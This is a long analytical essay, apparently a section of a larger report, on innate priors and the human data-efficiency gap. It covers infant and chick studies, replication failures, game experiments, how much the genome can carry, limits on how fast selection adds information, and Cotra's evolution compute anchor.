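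Both studies found that experience shapes how monkeys process faces, but their results differ on whether monkeys prefer faces without that experience. One study had ten monkeys and the other had three, too few for either to settle the question. The studies also used different pictures, and an early preference might have faded before Arcaro's team tested for it, as seems to happen in human infants.

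Even the weaker interpretation matters for counting data. A tendency to look at top-heavy patterns involves almost no knowledge of faces, but it would give an infant many more views of faces to learn from. This is close to Marblestone's proposal that the genome supplies signals that steer learning, while most of the content comes from experience.

### Objects and number

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, is the best-known advocate of core knowledge. In her view, infants start out expecting objects to hold together, move along continuous paths and not pass through one another. She also thinks they have separate systems for representing agents and approximate number.

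The age of the infants matters a great deal. In 1983 Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving behind a block that hid its middle. The infants later looked longer at two short rods than at one long one, as if they had assumed that the visible ends were connected. Alan Slater and colleagues (1990) found that newborns looked longer at the one long rod, which suggests that they had seen two pieces. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues (2006) changed how the rod moved, and newborns then treated the ends as connected. Newborns may therefore be able to connect the ends but lack the eyesight to do so with the original display.

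Some expectations about objects also change quickly with experience. Scott Johnson and colleagues (2003) tracked infants' eyes as a ball passed behind a screen. Six-month-olds often looked ahead to where it would reappear, while four-month-olds seldom did. After two minutes of watching the ball move in full view, the four-month-olds did about as well as the older infants. If two minutes of watching can do this, more than 1,000 hours could teach an infant a lot about objects.

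To test for an innate sense of number, Véronique Izard, Spelke and colleagues (2009) played newborns sequences of 4 or 12 syllables and showed them pictures of 4 or 12 shapes. The newborns, tested in groups of 16, looked longer when the numbers matched. Newborns have had almost no chance to learn such a match from sight, so this is some of the best evidence that a sense of approximate number is innate, though it comes from small groups tested by one team.

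In 1992, Karen Wynn tested five-month-olds on arithmetic. They saw a doll, then a screen hid it and a hand added a second doll behind the screen. The infants looked longer when the screen dropped to show one doll than when it showed two. Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks (2002) argued that infants prefer displays they have already seen and displays with more items, which would explain the result without any arithmetic. A meta-analysis by Christodoulou and colleagues (2017) covered 550 infants and found a reliable but modest difference in looking, with an effect size of 0.34 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores). The looking effect is therefore probably real, but the meta-analysis could not determine its cause.

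### Chicks in controlled worlds

Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, avoids the problem of earlier learning by raising newly hatched chicks in boxes whose walls are screens. A chick becomes attached to the first moving object it sees and then tries to stay near it, so its position shows which object it recognises. Cameras record each chick day and night, which gives far more data than a few minutes with an infant.

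In a 2013 experiment, each chick spent its first week with one virtual object, seen from a narrow range of angles. During the second week, most recognised the object from angles they had never seen. Wood and Samantha Wood later showed that chicks learned to do this when the object moved smoothly, but not when they saw the same views in scrambled order.

Prasad, Wood and Wood (2019) found a similar pattern for object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when hidden. Chicks developed it within days, even if they had never seen one object pass behind another. They did not develop it if the objects they saw moved in jumps.

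These results suggest that chicks' learning system has a built-in prior that the world changes smoothly, rather than a ready-made understanding of objects. Such a prior can save a lot of data even if it is very general, since each chick learned to recognise an object after seeing only one. But each chick watched that object for a week, which is a great deal of footage. Researchers have since trained neural networks on simulations of what the chicks saw.

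Other priors in chicks are more specific. According to *Research evidence from studies on filial imprinting, attachment, and early life stress*, newborn chicks innately prefer face-like patterns and things that move by themselves. But chicks can walk and feed themselves soon after hatching, so they may need more ready-made abilities than human infants.

### People who gain sight late

Project Prakash, which Pawan Sinha of MIT founded, treats blind children in India and studies how they learn to see. Most of the children studied had dense cataracts from birth.

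Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues (2011) tested five patients aged 8 to 17 within two days of surgery. Each patient felt a block and then had to pick it out by sight from a pair. They were right 58% of the time, little better than guessing. When they saw the first block instead of feeling it, they were right 92% of the time, so poor eyesight doesn't explain the failure. The patients the researchers retested improved within days. Linking how a shape feels to how it looks therefore seems to require a little visual experience.

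Yuri Ostrovsky and colleagues (2009) studied three people who had gained sight late. At first, the three divided still pictures into too many pieces, for example by treating the overlap between two shapes as a third object. Motion helped them straight away, because parts that moved together looked like one thing. This fits the results with chicks.

Some visual habits appeared without any practice. Tapan Gandhi and colleagues (2015) found that immediately after surgery, nine newly sighted children saw the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make the upper of two equal bars look longer. The children had never seen a road or a railway track, so they can't have learned from experience that converging lines indicate distance, which is a common explanation for the illusion. It may come from something simpler in how the visual system processes lines.

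Early experience can matter even when it is brief. In 2001 Richard Le Grand, Daphne Maurer and colleagues reported on 14 people born with cataracts who had surgery by about six months of age. At least nine years later, they were still worse than other people at noticing differences in the spacing of facial features. As with late access to sign language, later data did not fully replace the missing early data.

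### Claims that have not replicated

Until recently, textbooks credited infants with several social and abstract abilities that larger studies have not found. These abilities would help most to explain how humans learn language or culture quickly.

#### Imitation at birth

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues. An infant can't see her own tongue, so copying would require an innate link between other people's movements and her own. In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016), Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues showed 106 infants 11 actions at one, three, six and nine weeks old. Nine were gestures or sounds that an infant could copy, and two involved moving objects.

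The researchers found no gesture that infants made more often after seeing it than after seeing each of the other ten actions. Infants did stick out their tongues more after seeing someone else do it than after seeing a hand gesture, but no more than after seeing an open mouth, a happy face or a sad face. When the researchers compared tongues only with open mouths, as many earlier studies had, infants appeared to imitate at one week and nine weeks of age.

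Meltzoff and colleagues replied in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)* that the same data do contain evidence of tongue imitation, and they criticised the study's methods. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019) reported in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* that 42 newborns copied tongue, head and finger movements.

Davis, Redshaw and colleagues, in *Does neonatal imitation exist?*, combined 336 results from 26 papers, which cover 949 newborns according to the LangCog copy of the data. The average effect was large, at 0.68, but results varied widely. The corresponding author's institution explained some of this variation, while none of 13 differences in method did. Either some laboratories use an effective technique that nobody has identified, or flexible choices in running and analysing the studies created the effect. Several of these reviewers also worked on Oostenbroek's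 study, but their result at least shows that researchers cannot safely treat newborn imitation as an established prior.

#### Preferring helpers

Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported in 2007 that infants who had watched a puppet show preferred a character who helped another up a hill over one who pushed it down. All 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tried to repeat the result with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper.

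ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories, then ran a much larger test, reported by Lucca and colleagues (2025) in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and could use the data from 567. Of these, only 49.34% preferred the helper. The preference may still exist in a weaker form or at a later age. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found a preference using a different scene and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. But infants that age have watched people help one another for most of a year, so they could have learned the preference.

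#### Learning abstract rules

The result most relevant to language models came from Gary Marcus and colleagues in 1999. They played seven-month-olds two minutes of syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti", then tested them with new syllables. In each of three experiments, at least 15 of the 16 infants listened longer when the new syllables broke the pattern. The researchers concluded that infants can learn a rule about abstract positions, which some neural networks of the time could not do.

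In *ManyBabies 3*, Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) tested 839 infants aged 5 to 12 months for rule learning in 30 laboratories, and analysed data from 650. They found strong evidence of no effect. Only one of 31 samples showed any sign of rule learning, and neither age nor method made a difference. An earlier meta-analysis that they cite found an average effect of 0.25 across 91 studies, compared with 0.76 to 1.19 in the original 1999 experiments. The new study used different syllables, so it doesn't rule out that the original recordings would produce the original result. But the 1999 experiments alone are no longer enough to show that people learn rules from two minutes of data.

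*What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes one finding that has survived a ManyBabies test. Infants in 67 laboratories preferred the high-pitched, melodic speech that adults use with babies to ordinary adult speech. The recordings were in North American English, and the preference was stronger in infants growing up with that language, so experience accounts for some of the preference. McMillan and colleagues add that many tests give inconsistent results for the same infant on different occasions. Testing more infants makes the average more precise, but it doesn't show whether a long look means surprise, interest or confusion.

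### Taking priors away from adults

Another way to measure priors is to change a task so that they no longer help. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. They told players only how to move. They also made versions that looked different but had the same layout and solution, and had 120 new players try each one.

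| What the version changed | Average time | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 1 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 2.0 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 2.4 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 2.6 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice creams for spikes | 6.1 minutes | 3.4 |
| As in the version with disguised space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 4.2 |
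| Plain-block objects sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 4.3 |
| All the visual clues are hidden | 20 minutes | 11 |

The 20 minutes may be too low. Many players of the hardest version gave up, although the researchers raised the pay, and those who stayed were probably more able or patient. Players could also still rely on knowing that things fall and that the left key moves a character left. In otherwise normal versions, turning gravity sideways or reversing the controls raised the time to about 3 minutes.

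Dubey and colleagues argue that general priors, such as the idea that distinct objects are worth exploring, matter more than specific ones, such as the idea that keys open doors. The times support this less clearly than the paper suggests. Hiding what the objects were raised the time from 1.8 to 4.3 minutes, a factor of 2.4. Adding decoys to that version raised it to 7.7 minutes, a further factor of 1.8. The decoys therefore added more minutes but increased the time by a smaller factor.

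The researchers also compared people with a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses when they could recognise the objects and 6,500 when they could not. The program took about 4 million either way. Disguising the objects cut the human advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. If hiding every clue slowed people elevenfold in this game too, they would still be ahead by a factor of about 120. The remaining advantage could come from better learning or from the many priors that the disguises left in place. It is also measured against a program from 2017, and later systems such as EfficientZero V2 learn from far less play.

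Priors can also hurt performance. In another game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Like Ann with the fair coin, the people were confident because of experience that did not apply.

### Giving priors to a program

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did the opposite and built human-like priors into a program called EMPA. EMPA starts with the assumptions that the world contains objects of various kinds, that some chase or avoid others, and that objects affect one another only by touching.

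EMPA learns a game by comparing possible descriptions of its rules with what happens on the screen, using Bayesian statistics to favour those that fit. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions. Identifying one of them takes log₂(3.6 × 10^37), or about 125 bits, the information in the answers to 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. EMPA seeks informative observations by planning to bring together kinds of object it has not yet seen touch, and it tests its plans in an internal simulation before acting.

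The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people and with DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program, on 90 simple games. All objects were coloured blocks, so people could not use what they knew about keys and ladders. The score for learning efficiency was

(levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken).

In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. A person who completes all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, and EMPA did slightly better than that. DDQN took 250,000 steps to complete two levels and then got no further, scoring 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower than the person. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of people's in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22.

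EMPA had some unusual advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions, while people had to look at the screen. All its possible descriptions of a game were also in the language the games were written in, so its priors fitted these games almost perfectly. Tsividis and colleagues say it is unknown whether the approach would work in a world that fits those priors less well.

Byrnes objects that EMPA isn't a deep learning system, so its success is no evidence about why deep learning needs so much data. One reply in the discussion of Knoche's essay is that EMPA and Dubey's experiment support each other, because ordinary learning methods do well with good priors and people do badly without them. On this view, much of the human advantage must come from priors rather than from a better way of learning.

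Byrnes is right that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of priors. EMPA differs from DDQN in how it learns, explores and plans, as well as in what it assumes. When the researchers made EMPA explore at random, or removed parts of its planner, it failed many of the games. So adding EMPA's assumptions about objects to a neural network might help much less. The experiment does show that human-like efficiency at these games is possible without a brain-like algorithm, if somebody supplies the right structure.

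Neither experiment separates innate priors from learned ones. Dubey's players were adults, who had certainly learned that keys open doors and may or may not have learned that objects are worth exploring. Dubey and colleagues observe that the priors that mattered most also appear earliest in infancy, but this doesn't show that they are innate, because infants can learn things early. Programmers wrote EMPA's priors into it. Tsividis and colleagues attribute the human versions to evolution, development and culture, and leave open how much each contributes.

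### Which innate priors could save data

An innate prior can help explain the data gap only if it helps with the skill in question. In the table, "solid" means independent groups have repeated the finding. "Usable" means the evidence mostly agrees but comes from few studies or has a disputed explanation. "Weak" means large studies have failed to find the effect or small ones conflict.

| Claimed innate prior | Main evidence | Reliability | Could it save data in language or abstract work? |
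|---|---|---|---|
| Looking towards face-like patterns | Newborns in their first hour, and chicks | Solid as behaviour, usable as a prior about faces | Indirectly, by drawing attention to people who talk |
| Recognising faces without having seen any | Sugita's monkeys, against Arcaro's | Weak | Hardly |
| Expecting objects to last and hold together | Infants' looking times, conflicting newborn studies | Usable, but infants may learn much of it | Probably, by giving early nouns and verbs something to refer to |
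| Expecting smooth change in what one sees | Wood's chicks | Usable, and only in chicks | Hardly, except through better vision |
| A sense of approximate number | Newborns matching sounds to pictures, 550 infants in arithmetic tests | Usable | Somewhat in early arithmetic, much less in algebra |
| Imitation at birth | 949 newborns in conflicting studies | Weak | It would help children learn by copying |
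| Preferring helpers | 567 infants showed no preference | Weak | Little, except in choosing whom to learn from |
| Learning abstract rules from brief exposure | 650 infants showed no effect | Weak | It would help a great deal with grammar and reasoning |
| Preferring speech addressed to infants | 67 laboratories | Solid, but partly learned | Yes, by directing attention to simpler speech |

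## How much knowledge the genome can carry

Any innate prior that saves a child data must come from the child's parents, mostly through the genome. The genome is tiny compared with a language model, and its size severely limits how many facts people can inherit. Its size limits the usefulness of what they inherit much less, because a very short rule can save a learner a lot of data.

### From three billion bases to a few megabytes

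The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each base is one of four possibilities, so recording it takes two bits:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or 775 megabytes.

A person inherits one copy of the genome from each parent, but the two are so alike that the second adds little information. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, the size of a text file with one letter per base. His figure is four times too high, and correcting it strengthens his argument that the genome cannot hold a pretrained model.

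Much of the genome may do little to build a body. Harmful mutations tend to die out, so geneticists look for DNA that has changed unusually slowly over millions of years, a sign that selection preserves it. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put the share under detectable selection at less than 15%. Rands and colleagues (2014), whom they cite, give 8.2%. Counting all DNA that takes part in some biochemical process can overstate the functional share because, as Hledík and colleagues point out, such activity does not show that selection has shaped the sequence.

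The smallest figure in common use comes from *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a conversation between the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky guesses, in round numbers, that 90% of the genome is junk and that 10% of the rest wires the brain, which leaves 7.5 megabytes.

The table compares these figures with a frontier model of Patel's 5 trillion parameters, which takes up 10 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

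| Part of the genome | Size | Frontier model's multiple | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3.1 billion base pairs | 775 MB | 13,000 | Solid as a maximum |
| Under detectable selection, at most 15% | 116 MB | 86,000 | Usable |
| Under detectable selection, 8.2% | 64 MB | 160,000 | Usable |
| Coding for proteins, 1% to 2% | 8 to 16 MB | 650,000 to 1.3 million | Solid, but leaves out DNA that controls genes |
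| Wiring the brain, by Yudkowsky's guess | 7.5 MB | 1.3 million | Weak |

The estimates in the middle rows could be too high or too low. A base under selection often carries less than two bits, because several sequences can do the same job. But DNA without detectable selection could still hold a lot of information across many sites that each have a tiny effect.

### Wiring rules instead of weights

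The genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumes 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Identifying the neuron that each synapse connects to takes log₂(10^11), or about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

A small animal's genome has room to specify which of its neurons connect. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which pairs connect needs only 302 × 302, or about 91,000, bits, and its genome can hold 200 million bits.

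The brain may store much less than its number of synapses would imply. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that it holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information. Even by that estimate, the whole genome could hold only a sixteenth of what an adult has learned, and 7.5 megabytes could hold less than a thousandth. Patel is therefore right that evolution cannot have passed on anything like a pretrained model's weights.

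Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, does the same arithmetic but still thinks that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Zador proposes that the genome holds compressed rules for wiring a brain. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

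Such rules can also leave some things to be learned from experience. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps seems innate, but the contents of each map depend on where the rat has been. Byrnes's *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to an engineer's training code. This comparison is compatible with innate map-making, since training code also specifies a network's architecture.

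One objection is that 775 megabytes understates the inheritance, because DNA builds a brain only with the help of a cell's machinery and the laws of chemistry. *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* answers with the example of Minecraft, which generates a vast world from a short number called a seed. A player who wants a particular arrangement that takes 100 bits to specify would have to search through about 2^100 seeds to find it. Similarly, development can build an enormous brain from short instructions, but this does not make the extra detail useful, and selection can act on that detail only by choosing between genomes.

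### Testing a small genome in a neural network

Zador and his colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), using a small network as the genome of a larger one. They gave every neuron in the large network a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network.

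The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They used the small network's output as the large network's new starting point and repeated the cycle many times. Finally, they tested the large network with the connections the small one had generated, before any further training.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Score before learning | Score after ordinary training |
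|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Sorting photographs into ten categories | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
| Playing the video game BeamRider | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Close to the trained score | About twice the untrained score |

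Guessing would score 10% on either image task. When the researchers shuffled the connections the small network produced for the digit task, accuracy fell to that level, so the small network must have captured which connections go where, not just their typical strengths.

In the photograph task, compression gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster. From 76%, it improved along the same curve as an ordinary network that had reached 76% by training. A genome like this saves only the data needed for the early part of learning.

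The head start sometimes carried over to other tasks. A compressed network built for photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training images, compared with 20 for a network starting from scratch. The compressed network did as well as a direct copy of the trained photograph network, which has 92 times as many parameters. But a compressed network built for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one starting from scratch.

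These experiments show that a short description can produce a competent network, but they make evolution's task look too easy. The small network learned directly from the large one's trained connections, whereas children do not inherit what their parents' brains have learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this. The networks were also compressed by a factor of only hundreds or a few thousand, far short of the 600,000 that the human brain would need. Finally, the researchers used the training data to make the small network, so whether to count that data is the same question as whether to count the experience of a child's ancestors.

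### The most an ideal learner could save

Known theorems limit how much data a genome could replace for an ideal learner. The calculation below illustrates those theorems but does not measure anything about people.

In the earlier hidden-rule example, a program with about a million candidate rules needed 20 examples, each of which halved the list. A hint that cut the list to a thousand would contain about 10 bits and save 10 examples. For a learner this efficient, each bit of prior knowledge replaces one bit of data.

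Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, extended this kind of learning to every pattern a computer could produce. His ideal learner considers all possible programs for predicting the data. It gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^−L, so shorter programs count for more, and then updates the weights by Bayes's rule. Write K(truth) for the length of the shortest program that gives the true probabilities. That program starts with a weight of at least 2^−K(truth), so the learner's probability for the whole of the data is at least

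2^−K(truth) × the true probability of the data.

A learner's loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. Taking −log₂ of both sides therefore gives

learner's total loss ≤ loss from the true probabilities + K(truth).

However long the data continues, the learner's total excess loss never exceeds K(truth). If the learner starts with a genome, the limit falls to K(truth given genome), the length of the shortest program that can consult the genome. But anyone can describe the truth by writing out the genome and then adding that shorter program, so

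K(truth) ≤ K(genome) + K(truth given genome) + a constant.

The genome can therefore lower the limit by at most about its own length, which is 6.2 × 10^9 bits for the whole genome, or 60 million bits for Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes. It can also lower the losses themselves by at most about that much, because the learner without a genome already considers the program that writes out the genome and then predicts as the learner with the genome does.

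The number of tokens that a limit in bits can cover depends on how much worse the learner without the genome does per token. If it does worse by an average of 0.1 bits a token, the whole genome could account for the difference over at most 62 billion tokens, and 7.5 megabytes could account for it over at most 600 million. At 0.01 bits a token, the limit for the whole genome rises to 620 billion tokens, about 4% of Llama 3.1's training text.

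The limit applies only to Solomonoff's learner, which has to consider every possible program. No brain or computer can do that, so we cannot conclude from the limit that inheritance explains almost none of the data gap.

### Why a few lines of code can save far more

The other program in the hidden-rule example only stored the numbers it had seen, and needed about 7,500 examples. A few lines of code can describe a systematic list of a million candidate rules. Giving the program those lines and a way to use them would save it more than 7,000 examples. An ideal learner would gain very little from them because it would already consider every such list.

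Convolution, a way of wiring image networks, works similarly. Suppose a network must detect a short vertical stroke anywhere in a 28-by-28-pixel picture. The stroke fits inside a 5-by-5-pixel patch, which can sit in 24 × 24, or 576, positions.

In a fully connected layer, the detector for each position has its own connection to all 784 pixels, for a total of about 450,000 weights. A stroke in one corner doesn't train the detector for another corner, so each detector must be trained separately. In a convolutional layer, each detector is connected only to its own patch and all detectors share the same 25 weights, so a stroke anywhere trains all of them. If one detector needs 100 examples, the fully connected layer needs 57,600 and the convolutional layer needs 100.

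A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has almost a million positions, so the saving is almost a millionfold, even though the rule does not get any longer. Convolution saves less in practice, because real pictures do not show every shape equally often in every place, but the saving does not depend on the length of the rule.

The rule contains very little information. A fully connected layer can represent everything that a convolutional layer can, but ordinary training does not produce the same detector at every position until the training data has included strokes at every position. The few lines of code that specify the rule make it unnecessary to learn this from data. Kim and colleagues' experiments had a similar result on a smaller scale. They halved the data a language model needed, mainly by strengthening weight decay, which is a single number.

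Zador considers convolution, which was partly inspired by the wiring of the visual system, the kind of constraint that evolution would supply to an animal. Shuvaev and colleagues used a convolutional network for photographs and kept that structure throughout, so the compressed genome did not have to encode it. The 92-fold figure therefore leaves out one of the network's most useful priors.

Patel's size argument therefore rules out a large inherited store of facts but not a large inherited advantage in learning. Forecasters can still disagree about what this means for timelines. If a few megabytes of rules explain human efficiency, engineers might be able to write equivalent rules, as Byrnes expects. But short rules can be very hard to find, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years to find them.

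### How fast selection adds information

The rate at which selection adds information to a genome also limits what people could have inherited. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed a measure of this information in 1961. If a type that makes up a fraction p of the population takes over completely, selection has added log₂(1/p) bits. This comes to one bit for a type that starts as half the population, and ten bits for a type that starts as one in 1,024.

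According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura showed that this equals the "cost of natural selection", a measure of how many deaths it takes for one variant to replace another. The definition is still disputed. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that with only two possible types, selection can never create more than one bit.

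Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript*, defends a limit that he first derived in 1995. If each pair of parents has N offspring, the information expressed in a species' bodies and behaviour can grow in the long run by at most about

log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

If two parents have four offspring and two survive to replace them, the limit is one bit per generation for the whole organism. With eight offspring, it is two bits.

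The physicist David MacKay found that sexual reproduction could allow much faster gains. In his model, each of G sites in the genome is good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. In a random population, this number varies between individuals by roughly √G. Removing the less fit half raises the average by a similar amount. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genes and restores the variation, so the next generation can gain as much again. For a genome of 100 million bits, this comes to about 10,000 bits per generation, compared with only about one bit without recombination.

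Worden calls MacKay's model absurd because the effects of genes do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, so he thinks multiplying the effects would be more realistic. The difference matters for parts that are useless alone, but less for genes with small effects. Selection in MacKay's model depends only on which individuals are in the fitter half, and multiplying many numbers close to one ranks individuals in much the same order as adding small amounts.

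Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C.

Here N is the size of the population and C measures how much fitness varies within it. The constant k is 2 if selection acts on both parents and 1 if reproduction is asexual. Very strong selection on a single mutation gains only about one bit per unit of C, which is why earlier researchers found such low limits. Weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit of C.

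Weak selection is more efficient because it only shifts the odds of which variant eventually takes over the population and leaves the rest to chance. Strong selection also makes that variant spread quickly, which uses up variation in fitness without changing what the genome finally contains. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, selection maintained only 0.088 bits at each of 1,000 sites, which together gave 88 bits about a trait.

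With a population of 10,000, two selected parents and a C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

### Since the split from chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly 6 million years ago, which is 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Worden supposes, for illustration, that a tenth of all new information concerns the nervous system.

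| Maximum rate | New information in the whole genome | A tenth for the nervous system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per generation, from Worden's limit with four offspring | 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes | 3 kilobytes |
| 600 bits per generation, from Hledík and colleagues' example | 144 million bits, or 18 megabytes | 1.8 megabytes |

At 16 bits per parameter, 30 kilobytes would store about one of the compressed networks that sorted photographs into ten categories. Even 18 megabytes is only about 2% of the genome. Both figures are upper limits, and they differ by a factor of 600 mostly because nobody has measured how much human evolution relied on weak selection at many sites.

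Either way, people must share most of their innate brain design with other animals. Worden estimates that half a billion years of animal evolution could have put at most 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, into the design of any brain, which is a sixth of Yudkowsky's guess. Worden concludes that the human brain grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits. Zador likewise sees no evidence that the human brain uses any principle that the mouse brain doesn't.

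Worden also uses his limit to argue against a theory of language from Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues. They propose that people acquired "merge", an operation that combines expressions into ever larger ones, in a single event within the last 200,000 years. Worden supposes merge would need 24 bits of new design. In a breeding population of about 2^13, or 8,000, the chance that somebody has the right 24 bits by luck is 2^13 × 2^−24, or about one in 2,000.

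That does not rule the theory out. Worden himself dismisses an evolutionary account only if it requires an event less likely than one in a billion. His figure also covers only one generation, and 200,000 years contain about 8,000 generations. If each generation were an independent draw, the right 24 bits would have turned up about four times. Worden argues that anything shorter than 24 bits would be remarkably little design for such an important ability, but convolution is a very short rule that makes an enormous difference. A change that small could have greatly reduced the number of words a child needs, though nobody has identified one in the genome.

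## How much computation evolution used

The human genome holds at most 775 megabytes, but evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals to produce it. Some forecasters estimate how much computation that search took and use it as a biological anchor for how much AI training might need. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) gives the best-known estimate, about 10^41 FLOP. TAI is transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If engineers' methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, 10^41 FLOP should be enough to train it.

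*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt's review of criticisms of Cotra's figure, cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4. Evolution's total is about five quadrillion times as large.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra multiplies three numbers:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP a second each = 10^41 FLOP.

The first is the time since neurons appeared. Almost all animals have neurons, so she assumes the first nervous systems arose around the time animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds down.

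The other two numbers are for nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and Cotra assumes that each one's nervous system, with about 7,500 synapses, performs 10,000 FLOP a second. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP a second. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP a second each would add almost as much, 7 × 10^24. But people were rare or absent for nearly all of the period, while tiny animals have probably always been common, so Cotra treats the average animal as a nematode.

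The total depends heavily on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10,000 FLOP a second allows about 33 FLOP a second per neuron. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives about 1,000 FLOP a second for a very simple model of a neuron and 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one. Using the realistic model for every nematode would raise Cotra's total to 3.6 × 10^45 FLOP.

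Shulman and Bostrom made their own estimate eight years before Cotra. They estimated that there are 10^24 insect neurons, raised this tenfold to 10^25 to cover other animals, and calculated how fast a computer would have to run to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year. Their answer, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP a second, implies a total of 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The bottom of the range looks like a mistake, because the neuron models they mention that need the least computation would give a total of about 3 × 10^41. Cotra's figure is therefore close to the lowest that their method supports.

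Cotra leaves out any computation cells did before neurons existed and the computation needed to simulate DNA, which for animals with very few neurons might exceed that needed to simulate their nervous systems. But she also makes no deduction for the ways engineers could easily improve on nature. She hopes these omissions roughly cancel, calls this a fudge, and says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other.

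### Simulating the animals' surroundings

Cotra counts only the computation done by brains, not what it would take to simulate the world they evolved in. Ahuja and Schmidt describe two critics who raised this point. Jennifer Lin argued that rerunning evolution would also take a complex environment, bodies to connect brains to it, and as wide a range of possible brain designs as evolution explored. She gave no figure. Nuño Sempere suggested two environments with known computing requirements, the game Minecraft at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP a second and a simulation of Earth's atmosphere at about 4 × 10^13.

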